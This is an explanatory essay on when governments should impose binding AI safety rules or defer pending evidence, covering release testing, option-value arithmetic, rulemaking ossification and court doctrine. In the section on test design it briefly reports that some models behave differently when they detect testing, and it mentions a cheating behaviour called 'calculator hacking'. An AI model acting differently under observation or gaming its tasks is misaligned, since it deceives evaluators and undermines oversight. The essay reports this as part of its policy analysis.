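# When to Set Binding AI Safety Rules and When to Wait for the Facts

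## Safety questions that turn on facts

Governments often have to choose rules for artificial intelligence before anyone has established the facts that good rules depend on. A regulator may not know whether a test detects a dangerous ability, or how often a safeguard fails once millions of people use the product. It can issue a legally enforceable rule anyway, wait, or do something in between, such as ordering developers to collect the missing evidence. Regulators of nuclear power, workplace chemicals, food additives and aircraft have faced the same choice, and much of the thinking about it is older than modern AI.

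A regulator may have to decide whether to make developers pass a particular test before releasing an AI model. Real proposals come close to this. In September 2026, US congressman Josh Gottheimer introduced a bill to have the National Security Agency examine the most powerful models before release (New Jersey 101.5, *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*). The agency would have 30 days, with one possible extension, to find out whether a model could launch a cyberattack or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A Senate draft from the same month would let the federal government block unsafe models altogether (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The usefulness of such powers depends largely on how well the tests identify dangerous models.

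*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of how OpenAI's GPT-5-series models would behave with what they did after release. One common kind of test gives the new model prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this test had predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers' own method takes real past conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. It got the direction right 92% of the time on the same categories. However, on the score the researchers had chosen in advance, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Their forecast for a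 form of cheating they call "calculator hacking" was too low by a factor of 21, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 against an actual 35.2.

Smaller choices in test design also affect the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test, so the same model could pass or fail depending on the format. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

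Whether to make the test a condition of release is therefore a *fact-dependent question*, meaning a safety question whose right answer would change if certain facts turned out differently. Requiring a test that predicts well keeps dangerous models off the market, while requiring one that predicts badly delays developers and falsely reassures the public. A *binding rule* is a requirement that the authorities can legally enforce. *Deferral* is a decision to leave the question without a binding answer for now, or to postpone when the answer applies.

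### What research can settle

A regulator needs to know how likely the harm is and whether the safeguard works. These are questions of fact, even when they are hard to answer. The regulator must also decide how much risk the public should accept, and in return for what, which depends on values.

Suppose the research were finished, and everyone agreed on how much good a model would do and how often it would give an attacker usable help after passing the test, say once in ten million conversations. One official would still release it and another would not. They agree on every measurement, so a further measurement cannot show that either is mistaken. The scientists whom governments asked to assess AI risk after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit accepted this limit on their work. Their *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) left policymakers to judge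 how much caution to show towards risks that remain ambiguous.

Regulators do not always lack the research they need. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes the science of preventing AI-made child abuse images as comparatively mature. It attributes the remaining weaknesses in protection to too little standardisation and adoption, and to safeguards that users can remove too easily. Missing science would therefore be a weak reason to delay a rule in that field.

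### General facts and facts about one party

Facts also differ in whom they concern. The American administrative lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis drew the standard distinction in a 1942 article. *Rethinking Legislative Facts* (Proctor, 2024) traces that article's history. Davis called facts about the immediate parties to a case "adjudicative facts", and those that inform an agency's judgement on a question of law or policy "legislative facts". For example, whether one company's model helped a tester break into a server last March is an adjudicative fact. Whether a test predicts how models generally behave in use is a legislative fact, which can ground a rule for every developer.

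The distinction affects how an agency may establish facts. A company that disputes an agency's allegations about the company's conduct can usually expect a hearing similar to a trial. For general facts, the agency can rely more freely on studies, surveys and its staff's knowledge. Courts also treat the two kinds of fact differently. Rule 201 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, restricts when a judge may accept an adjudicative fact without proof, but does not apply to general facts.

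Proctor would drop the category of legislative facts, arguing that it combines facts that supply a premise for the rule itself with facts that only help a court apply the rule to the people before it. The first kind is what matters to a regulator. In AI, though, the two kinds can be hard to tell apart. A handful of companies build the most capable models, so a "general" finding about such models may rest on four or five products whose makers are easy to identify.

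A rule based on a factual premise can be challenged when the premise fails. Proctor recounts *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), in which the US Supreme Court reconsidered a rent control law that it had earlier upheld because of a public emergency. The emergency had since abated, and the Court wrote that, on the facts it then knew, it would have to say that the law "has ceased to operate".

### Questions that science cannot answer in practice

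Waiting for the facts makes sense only if research can establish them. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg proposed the word "trans-scientific" for questions that look factual and can be stated in the language of science, but that science cannot answer. His main example was radiation. Experiments at high doses showed that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that standard-setting bodies then considered acceptable, would raise the rate by half a per cent. Checking this directly at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 8 billion mice.

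At 60% confidence, the number of mice needed falls to 195 million, which is still far too many to be feasible. The size of the experiment depends on how sure one wants to be, and the experiment can't settle that. The part of the question that looked purely factual therefore includes a value judgement.

Very rare accidents raise the same difficulty. An engineer can calculate that a reactor has a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe each year, but someone would have to run perhaps a thousand reactors for ten thousand years to observe that rate. And the calculation covers only the kinds of failure people have thought of.

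A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. This distinction is more useful to a regulator, because waiting can be worthwhile when an answer is merely late. Economists use the term "option value" for the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. If no answer is coming, delay needs some other justification.

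AI testing has questions of both sorts, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates roughly where the border lies. Suppose a model is either bad, producing harmful output on a fraction *p* of test prompts, or acceptable, with a rate half as high. After *n* independent prompts without a single harmful output, the odds that the model is bad shrink by the factor

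[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ.

AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful prompts. If a bad model errs once in 100 prompts, a clean result on all 520 is real evidence, and a regulator who began at even odds would then put the chance that the model is bad at about 7%. If a bad model errs once in 1,000 prompts, the same result leaves that chance at about 44%, so the regulator has learned almost nothing. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds that the model is bad once the harm rate drops below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that help with weapons is that rare, since nobody has good figures, but argues that a clean benchmark could not certify safety if it were.

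Using more prompts is one remedy, and using a more skilled tester is another. If a tester could draw harmful output from 90% of bad models but only 10% of acceptable ones, a single attempt that produced nothing harmful would cut the odds that a model is bad to a ninth of what they were. Someone would first have to establish those percentages, which is also a factual question, but a far more tractable one than counting one-in-a-million failures. Weinberg saw a similar way out of the radiation dispute. Engineers learned to build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of what the original standards allowed, and regulators began to lower the limits even though nobody had done the mouse experiment needed to settle the dispute.

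### From silence to a fixed rule

A regulator facing an open question has options besides ruling and waiting. The table lists the options in order of how much they commit the regulator, and shows how each would apply to the release test.

| Response | What it would mean for the release test |
|---|---|
| Silence | The regulator takes no position, and developers test as they please |
| Guidance | The regulator publishes advice on testing, which developers may ignore |
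| Voluntary technical standard | A standards body specifies the test, and developers choose whether to use it |
| Case-by-case decision | The regulator judges one model at a time, and each decision binds only its developer |
| Evidence-producing duty | Every developer must run the test and report the result, but there is no pass mark |
| Provisional rule | Every developer must pass, and the rule states how the regulator will revise it |
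| Fixed rule | Every developer must pass, with no set route to revision |

Commitment here means how far the regulator has settled the general question, not how severe the measure is. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July 2026 bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Few measures are harsher for the company, but the order would settle nothing about anyone else's model. A duty to produce evidence is less severe but applies to everyone. It makes producing evidence mandatory and leaves the decision about acceptable risk for later.

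It is sometimes unclear whether a measure is binding. President Trump described an agreement with the industry on AI safety principles as "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. The agreement is not a binding rule in the sense used here, because authorities cannot enforce a moral obligation. Much federal testing of AI models is also voluntary. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*, a House bill of August 2026 would let government evaluators ask developers more about AI systems that help to build their successors, but developers could still decline to take part.

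In May 2026 the White House was considering a review of new models that would not necessarily stop a release. Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model without consequence is not meaningful oversight. This seems right if the aim is protection, but a mandatory review with no pass mark could still show whether the test predicts anything, provided that someone later compares the results with what the models did in use. A voluntary review would give less protection and less evidence, because the developers with the most to hide could stay out of it.

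Standards bodies have no power to punish anyone, but a statute or regulation can make a voluntary standard binding by requiring companies to comply with it. A company that departs from the standard then breaks the law. If the law names one edition, the legal duty stays the same when the standards body publishes a better one. If it covers whatever edition is current, it in effect lets a private committee amend the law. In Weinberg's account, the 170-millirem radiation limit appears both as the dose that standard-setting bodies considered acceptable and in the regulations of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors. European law has a softer variant, the harmonised standard, which companies can follow to show that they comply with an EU law.

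### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the best-known statement of the regulator's predicament in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, where they call it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. A government that acts too soon risks "entrenching ineffective interventions", they write, and one that waits for conclusive proof may leave the public exposed to serious harm. They recommend no particular policy.

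The dilemma is sharp only to the extent that early rules become entrenched, because a mistaken rule that the regulator repeals a year later does limited damage. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser call the choice between misguided rules and dangerous inaction a fallacy, because it assumes that lawmakers get only one attempt. They also reject waiting for certainty, since not acting is itself a decision that shapes what happens next. But they concede that agreement on rules is hard to win, that institutions favour stability, and that rules tend to persist even when new evidence counts against them. This concession undercuts much of their objection. Lawmakers can always revise rules in principle, but how often they do is another question of fact.

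The dilemma also has two sources that call for different remedies. One is scientific ignorance, since in many cases nobody knows how a model will behave. The other is what the international report calls information asymmetry, where developers know things about their training data, safety problems and internal tests that outsiders do not. Waiting alone does little to reduce this asymmetry, because developers may learn more each year while the public learns little. For example, OpenAI's researchers could check their forecasts against roughly 1.3 million real conversations because the company holds the logs. When they used public chat data instead, as an outside auditor would have to, the forecasts were still informative but weaker. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures to produce evidence sooner, including safety evaluations, disclosure requirements,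 incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Bengio and colleagues consider the disclosure and reporting schemes too new for anyone to know how useful they will be.

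## How to calculate what waiting is worth

Economists can calculate option value, the gain from keeping a choice open. They borrowed the idea from finance. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of an investor who buys land with gold deposits that cost too much to mine. The purchase can still make sense because the owner can choose to mine if the cost falls. The amount the investor pays for that choice reflects its option value.

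Waiting preserves an option only under certain conditions. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on when companies should adopt AI, takes three from earlier management research: a credible right to act later, limited losses in the meantime, and a real decision to make when the time comes. A regulator who will never get the question back on the agenda does not meet the first condition, so waiting amounts to deciding not to act.

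Acting can also keep choices open. Some greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, so a government that cuts emissions early leaves its successors more room if the damage proves severe. Sunstein calls this "act, then learn", as opposed to "wait and learn". *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, applies similar reasoning to AI and argues that, if transformative AI is possible, the case for radical efforts to preserve options is overwhelming. Option value therefore favours delay only when the rule is harder to undo than the harm.

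### A law as an investment

*The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2001) compares adopting a law to buying a productive asset. Lawmakers incur the cost at the start, and society receives the benefits over many years. The cost is sunk, meaning that nobody can recover it if the law fails. The benefits are uncertain, and lawmakers can usually postpone the decision.

The usual test of a proposed law is whether its expected benefits exceed its costs, which compares having the law with never having it. A law can pass that test and still be premature. Lawmakers who enact it today give up the chance to wait for better information before deciding, so its expected benefits must exceed its costs plus the value of that chance.

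According to Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, the model favours delay to the extent that four conditions hold:

- the costs of lawmaking are sunk;
- the legal environment is becoming more certain;
- the rule's value is growing over time;
- the rule's immediate benefits are small.

The condition about certainty fails for questions that research cannot answer in practice, such as Weinberg's. Parisi and colleagues also consider a version in which lawmakers learn by putting the law into effect and so have a reason to act sooner.

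In Fagan and Khan's own model, delay has another disadvantage. Citizens and companies can take precautions that make a coming law more effective, but they invest less in them the later the law is due, because the crisis may arrive first. The best starting date is therefore earlier than it would be if the date did not affect precautions. This result holds only where private precautions and the law reinforce each other. An AI developer might likewise build a testing team for a rule due next year but ignore one due in ten years.

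### Sunk costs and irreversible harm

Parisi and colleagues count the cost of making a law, but the cost of obeying it may be much larger, and is often sunk too. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives the example of power companies that must install scrubbers to clean their smoke. If the pollution later proves harmless, the companies can't recover the money, which is a reason to wait. But the pollution may also do permanent damage, which is a reason to act. Since both the spending and the damage are irreversible, regulators can only tell which reason is stronger by putting numbers on both.

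Pindyck works through the example of a policy that costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable, and ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and the stock of pollution decays by 2% a year. In ten years the damage per ton will be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. The ordinary cost-benefit test favours adopting the policy at once, for a net gain of $0.5 billion. Waiting ten years and adopting it only if the damage is $30 yields $87 million more, because delay saves $1.330 billion in expected policy costs and adds $1.243 billion in expected pollution damage.

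That margin is narrow, and modest changes in the assumptions reverse it. If the pollution decays by only 1% a year, more of the damage lasts, and acting now is better by $162 million. Acting now is also better, by $98 million, if the government can recover 90% of the policy's cost when it abandons the policy.

Greater uncertainty favours waiting. Suppose the damage per ton will either fall to zero or rise to $40. The average is unchanged, but the advantage of waiting grows to $506 million. If the damage is high, the government adopts the policy anyway, so the gain from waiting comes from not wasting $2 billion if the damage is low. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". In a fuller version of the model, the government can act at any time, and on Pindyck's central assumptions it should hold off until the expected benefits are more than twice the cost.

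### A worked example

*Reregulation and the Regulatory Timeline* (Molk and Rowell, 2016) suggests several ways for agencies to account for future decisions, from a qualitative discussion to formal option pricing. A small decision tree falls between these two and needs only arithmetic.

Suppose an AI product may have a dangerous flaw, and the probability that the hazard is real is 0.3. If it is real and nobody regulates it, it does harm of 30 in period one and 100 in period two (in millions of dollars, say). A fully effective rule costs 35, all of it sunk. The expected costs are:

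- **Rule now:** 35.
- **Never rule:** 0.3 × (30 + 100) = 39.
- **Wait, learn the truth, and rule only if the hazard is real:** 0.3 × (30 + 35) = 19.5.

If the choice were now or never, the regulator should adopt the rule now. But waiting has an expected cost 15.5 lower than adopting the rule now, and that difference is the option value. Waiting avoids the cost of the rule in the 70% of cases where the hazard isn't real, which saves 24.5 on average, but it allows the first-period harm in the other 30%, which adds 9 on average.

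The cost of waiting does not depend on the second-period harm of 100. If that harm were 1,000, waiting would still cost 19.5. This is Pindyck's good news principle again, and a regulator should be suspicious of the result because it assumes that the regulator learns the truth in time and that a late rule works perfectly.

Suppose first that the truth emerges only with probability *q*. If it does not emerge, the regulator faces an expected second-period harm of 30, which is less than the rule's cost of 35, and so never rules. Waiting then costs

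19.5*q* + 39(1 − *q*) = 39 − 19.5*q*,

which is less than 35 only when *q* exceeds about 0.21. Here even a research programme with a one-in-four chance of success would justify the delay.

Waiting also allows harm during the first period. If learning is certain, ruling now becomes the better choice once that harm exceeds about 82, because 0.3 times the harm is then more than the 24.5 that waiting saves.

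A late rule may also be weaker than an early one, because legislators often exempt products already in use (grandfathering), as the EU's AI Act does for some systems. If the exemption halves what a late rule prevents in period two, waiting costs 0.3 × (30 + 35 + 50) = 34.5 and loses almost all of its advantage.

Repealing an early rule may recover part of its cost, for instance because much of that cost is yearly testing that can stop. If repeal would recover half the cost should the hazard turn out not to be real, the expected cost of adopting the rule now is 35 − 0.7 × 17.5 = 22.75.

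| Assumptions | Rule now | Wait | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 35 | 19.5 | Wait |
| Truth emerges with probability 0.2 | 35 | 35.1 | Rule now, barely |
| First-period harm of 90 | 35 | 37.5 | Rule now |
| Late rule prevents half the period-two harm | 35 | 34.5 | Wait, barely |
| Repeal recovers half the cost | 22.75 | 19.5 | Wait |
| Weaker late rule and recoverable cost together | 22.75 | 34.5 | Rule now |

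The last row shows why a regulator should also vary the assumptions together. Neither the exemption nor the recoverable cost changes the answer on its own, but together they favour ruling now by a wide margin.

The value of waiting depends a lot on whether we learn about a risk faster than the harm arrives. The textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about climate policy. Waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and a risk of fast tipping points favour early action.

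### How much detail to fix in advance

A regulator who decides to act must still choose how specific to be. A law could require developers to take reasonable care and leave courts to decide afterwards what that meant, or it could specify the test and the pass mark. American lawyers call the vague version a "standard" and the specific one a "rule". A "standard" in this sense is different from the technical standards that bodies such as ISO publish.

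*Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of specific rules and vague requirements. A specific rule usually costs more to create, since someone has to investigate the question beforehand. A vague requirement costs more each time a company has to interpret it or a court has to apply it. Setting the details in advance is therefore worth the cost when the same situation recurs often. If drafting them costs an extra 100 and saves 2 in every later case, the savings cover the cost after 50 cases. People are also more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

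This argument supports detailed rules for products such as hiring software that thousands of employers use in similar ways. It is weaker for the few most capable AI models, because each differs from the last and a detailed test might apply to only a few releases before going out of date.

Lawmakers can fix a law's content early without making it detailed because, as Kaplow stresses, how detailed a law is and when it gets its content are separate questions. A speed limit, for example, is set in advance and consists of one number. A duty of reasonable care instead lets lawmakers bind developers at once and postpone the factual question, but developers must then guess what a court will later consider reasonable.

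### When learning depends on use

The worked example assumes that we learn the facts as time passes. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes a similar assumption in a model of a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster. After a disaster, some sectors cannot switch back. Society learns about the risk as years pass without a disaster, and it learns at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the new technology.

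In their numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it is expected to arrive in 20 years. Twenty years without one reduce the probability to about 8%. If it struck, half the sectors using the technology could not abandon it, and the yearly damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later, reaching full adoption after about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year.

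If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A faster-improving technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because its benefits lie further in the future, a short delay loses little of their total value. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private companies adopt too quickly when others bear part of the damage. They present this as a first attempt and concede that early adoption might help people learn about misuse.

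Gans (2024) builds a model on that possibility in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. The model has two periods, and people can discover harm in the first only if they use the technology. The more they use it, the more likely they are to discover the harm.

Suppose that full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 3 per period, and ignore discounting. Without any learning, society should adopt the technology only if the probability of harm, *p*, is below one third. If full use in period one reveals whether the technology is harmful, and society can then withdraw it, the expected value of adopting it is (1 − 3*p*) in period one and (1 − *p*) in period two. The sum is positive if *p* is below one half. When *p* is between one third and one half, a regulator may therefore allow a technology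 that they expect to do more harm than good in period one, in order to learn whether it is harmful.

Irreversible adoption makes both optimists and pessimists more moderate. At a 30% probability of harm, society would adopt the technology fully if it could learn nothing more, but should start at about 58% of full use if it can learn from early use. At 35%, it would refuse the technology if it could learn nothing more, but should start at about 46% if it can learn.

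These models therefore differ mostly over the factual question of whether laboratory tests and the passage of time can reveal the harm, or only use can. The answer probably varies by hazard. A laboratory can test whether an AI model helps with a known kind of cyberattack, but it is much less suited to finding out how years of using AI tutors affect students' motivation. Gans argues that laboratories may miss such indirect effects.

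Limited release is an option between the two. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that the regulator either allow a product's release or first require a trial on a limited number of users. After a trial, the regulator would either allow wider release or withdraw the product. In their model, each additional user raises the chance of learning something by less than the one before. With one plausible setting, a trial with a quarter of the users needed for certainty has a 50% chance of giving an answer. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example. The scheme works even if developers are privately more optimistic than the regulator, but taxes on expected harm fail in that case.

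Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning through both use and time. In their model, the regulator caps how far a company may scale up a technology in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. Among all the policies they consider, this cap gives the best worst-case result, whatever the company learns privately and however much it stands to gain. It is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon. A company that goes slower than the cap does no harm in the model, because going slower keeps open the choice to stop.

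### What the calculation cannot handle

All these calculations need a probability that the technology is harmful, and often nobody has one. In the worked example, when learning is certain, ruling now beats waiting only if the hazard is more than 54% likely. If experts' estimates run from 10% to 50%, they all favor waiting, so the disagreement does not matter. If they run from 30% to 80%, they support different decisions, and averaging them would hide that. Even Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap, which is designed for a regulator that doesn't know what the company knows, assumes that both start from the same known probability.

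Catastrophic losses make the difficulty worse. If the first-period harm in the worked example is one million instead of 30, ruling now has the lower expected loss whenever the hazard's probability exceeds about 3.5 in 100,000. Waiting would be justified at a probability of 1 in 100,000 but not at 1 in 10,000, and nobody can tell those two apart by observing accidents, for the reason Weinberg gave about reactors. Waiting also brings little useful knowledge if the first clear evidence is the catastrophe.

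Comparing expected costs also means treating a 30% chance of losing 130 as equivalent to a certain loss of 39. Few people would consider them equivalent if the larger loss were ruinous. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption for simplicity and acknowledge that society's attitude to risk can strongly affect the answer. Sunstein raises a different objection, that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, differ in kind from the money spent to prevent them. Calculating option value does not help in weighing such losses.

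The arithmetic also assumes that the regulator wants the lowest total cost and receives honest information, but politicians also have to consider elections. In the model of Gibbs and Shaver (2026), in *Dynamic Policy Development and Implementation*, voters can see when a politician puts a policy into effect, but they cannot judge its quality unless it visibly succeeds. Lobbyists may want a delay for their own reasons, and *Friendly Lobbying under Time Pressure* (2022) describes how they can get one by promising impatient legislators better information later. Companies can also raise the cost of a late rule. An article from Bocconi University gives the example of merging companies that integrate their platforms to make the merger harder for regulators to undo, and notes that such tactics strengthen the case for acting first.

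*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out that the people best placed to discover a harm may be reluctant to report it, because they often want more development than the regulator does. In the worked example, suppose the company pays for the rule and the public suffers the harm. If the truth is certain to emerge, waiting costs the company 10.5 on average. If it never emerges, the regulator never imposes the rule and the company pays nothing, while the public's expected loss rises from 9 to 39. The calculation treats the probability of learning the truth as given, but the company partly controls that probability and gains when it is low.

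## How a binding rule constrains later decisions

The worked example used a fixed cost for undoing a rule. In practice the cost varies and can grow so high that regulators keep a rule even though they know of a better one, which is called lock-in. Slow procedures and the money companies have already spent on compliance can cause lock-in. It can also happen when courts settle what the underlying law means, or when lawmakers elsewhere copy the rule before anyone has checked it.

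### The procedure for changing a rule

US federal agencies usually make binding rules by "notice and comment". The agency publishes a proposal, invites the public to comment, and then issues a final rule with answers to the important comments. Opponents can challenge the rule in court. *Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2017) explains that an agency that wants to revise a rule must normally repeat these steps. It can skip them for "good cause", for example when the change is minor and nobody is likely to object.

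These steps have become more demanding. In the 1970s federal courts began to take a "hard look" at agencies' reasoning, expecting detailed explanations, strong reasons for departing from past decisions, and evidence that the agency had considered alternatives. Presidents added their own reviews, and Jimmy Carter ordered agencies to prepare cost-benefit analyses of major rules. McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, argued that these requirements had made rulemaking so burdensome that agencies were looking for ways around it. Agencies issued some rules late, abandoned others halfway, and never proposed others, a problem lawyers call "ossification".

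Wansley (2016) points out in *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device* that courts examine new rules closely but rarely review an agency's failure to make one. An agency therefore runs little legal risk by leaving an outdated rule in place, but if it replaces the rule, it can expect a lawsuit from whoever preferred the old version.

### Has US rulemaking ossified?

Most of the early evidence for ossification came from case studies of rules that had gone badly. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) instead collected every notice-and-comment rule that the US Department of the Interior proposed or issued from 1950 to 1990, including 2,718 final rules. They compared the years up to 1975 with the supposedly ossified years that followed.

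| | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Final rules issued within 200 days of the proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
| Final rules issued within a year of the proposal | about 90% | about 65% |

The Interior Department's yearly output of rules rose by more than half between the two periods. Rules did take longer, but only 17 took as long as the five years McGarity had complained about. Some of the extra time also went into better explanations. The average final rule from the department's National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014. In 1959 the service dismissed all public comments on a rule in one sentence, whereas in 1986 it spent nearly 6,000 words answering comments on a rule about signs and structures in a Washington park. An earlier study by the same researchers, which covered non-routine rules from every federal agency over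 almost two decades, also cast doubt on ossification, according to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012).

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the Yackees had measured the wrong rules. Most rules are uncontroversial, and nobody thinks those are stuck. The problem is with the hundred or so rules each year that have large economic effects. He also objected that they had started timing too late, because an agency may work on a rule for years before proposing it. In a study of 90 air pollution rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the work took an average of four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it.

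Pierce inferred from that ratio that most of Interior's rules had really taken six to eight years. That inference is weak because it applies figures from technical pollution rules to a collection that he argues is mostly uncontroversial. His main objection is stronger, because the Yackees accept that particular rules can get stuck, and they could not count the rules that Interior was deterred from proposing. But Pierce concedes that nobody had systematically measured the high-stakes rules either.

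Wagner and colleagues, who include McGarity, studied 183 rules in four programmes run by the EPA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Federal Communications Commission. The agencies had revised 73% of the rules at least once after adopting them, and had issued 462 revisions in all. According to a 2016 draft of the same article, only a third of the revisions went through formal notice and comment. Many were trivial, such as one in which OSHA changed an "of" to an "or". But another OSHA revision, labelled a correction, changed "should" to "shall", which apparently turned advice about concrete construction into a legal requirement.

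Agencies can therefore adjust the details of a rule more easily than "ossification" suggests. But the number of revisions doesn't show whether they can change the most important part, such as a numerical limit. OSHA still enforces many chemical exposure limits it adopted in 1971. A binding safety limit for AI would almost certainly be one of Pierce's high-stakes rules, because a lot of money would depend on it and the companies it covered could afford to litigate for years. Regulators who adopt one should expect to keep it for a long time.

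### Companies that have already complied

A company that has spent money complying with a rule can lose that money if the rule changes. Suppose a regulator requires a particular safety test and a developer builds a laboratory to run it. If someone then invents a better test that needs no laboratory, even a developer that first opposed the requirement has a reason to defend the old test, because the new one would let its rivals get the same approval for less.

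Companies may start investing before a rule is final. *In House Regulators Documenting the Impact of Regulation on Internal Firm Structure* cites work by James Coleman (2017) on industries such as power generation, where regulators proposed stricter rules than they eventually adopted. Companies invested in response to the proposals before any court could review them.

American law gives such investments some protection. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, a 2025 case about flavoured e-cigarettes, manufacturers accused the Food and Drug Administration of changing its requirements after they had applied for approval. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the agency had not unlawfully changed position. JD Supra's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* explains that an agency may change an existing policy if it shows that it knows it is doing so and considers "serious reliance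 interests". Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) quotes a passage of the judgment saying that a company's belief about how leniently an agency will enforce the law is not such an interest. The developer with the laboratory would presumably have a better claim than one that had only hoped for lenient enforcement, but the agency could still change the test after taking the laboratory into account.

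Rules that are hard to change can also encourage investment. Nielson (2018) argues in *Sticky Regulations* that agencies often need private companies to invest in technology that doesn't exist yet, and that companies invest more readily when they expect the rules to last long enough for them to recover the money. An agency that could rewrite a rule in a month could not credibly promise that it would last. A company might, for example, spend five years developing tamper-proof monitoring for AI chips because a rule will require it, but probably not if the next official could drop the requirement at once.

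In an essay on net neutrality, Nielson concedes that slow procedure probably can't stabilise rules on controversial and prominent issues, and that legislation does this better. AI safety may well be such an issue. Slow procedure could then delay improvements to an AI safety rule when the evidence changes, without ensuring that the rule survives a change of government.

### Old laws and new readings

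An agency can sometimes avoid asking legislators for a new law by reinterpreting the existing one. For forty years US courts made this fairly easy. In *Chevron* (1984), the Supreme Court considered whether "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act could mean a whole industrial plant instead of each piece of polluting equipment in it. The EPA had changed its interpretation over the years, and the Court upheld the latest one. It held that when a law was ambiguous, judges had to accept any permissible reading the agency chose.

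The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice. Courts must now decide for themselves what a law means. In the Court's view, every law has a single best meaning, fixed when the legislature enacts it. Judges may still learn from an agency's view, particularly if the agency adopted it around the time of enactment and has kept to it since. This gives an agency's first interpretation an advantage over any later one. If an agency decides in year one that a law on "high-risk systems" does not cover AI agents, then changes its mind in year five after a series of accidents, its earlier view will count against it.

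When the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, it said that earlier rulings upholding particular agency actions still stand, and that their reliance on *Chevron* is not enough reason to overturn them. So an agency interpretation that a court upheld before then keeps its protection, while a new one has to persuade a judge on its merits.

Courts still review an agency's factual findings and policy choices deferentially if the agency has reasoned properly. A judge would decide what "dangerous capability" means in a statute, but would be slower to reject an agency's finding that a particular model has one. Congress can also let an agency define a term. A law on nuclear plants, for example, requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase by regulation. Words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable"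 in a statute can also give an agency discretion.

The ruling therefore matters most for laws that leave a key term undefined and do not say who may define it. If Congress expects the facts about AI to change, it can authorise a named agency to update the definition. The Court wanted fewer changes of interpretation because, it wrote, *Chevron* left people who tried to plan around agency action "in an eternal fog of uncertainty".

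### A provisional number spreads

Lawmakers often copy a number from an earlier law, because they would have to research a new one and defend it against critics. They have done this in AI with compute thresholds, which impose legal duties on a model if training it took more than a set number of arithmetic operations.

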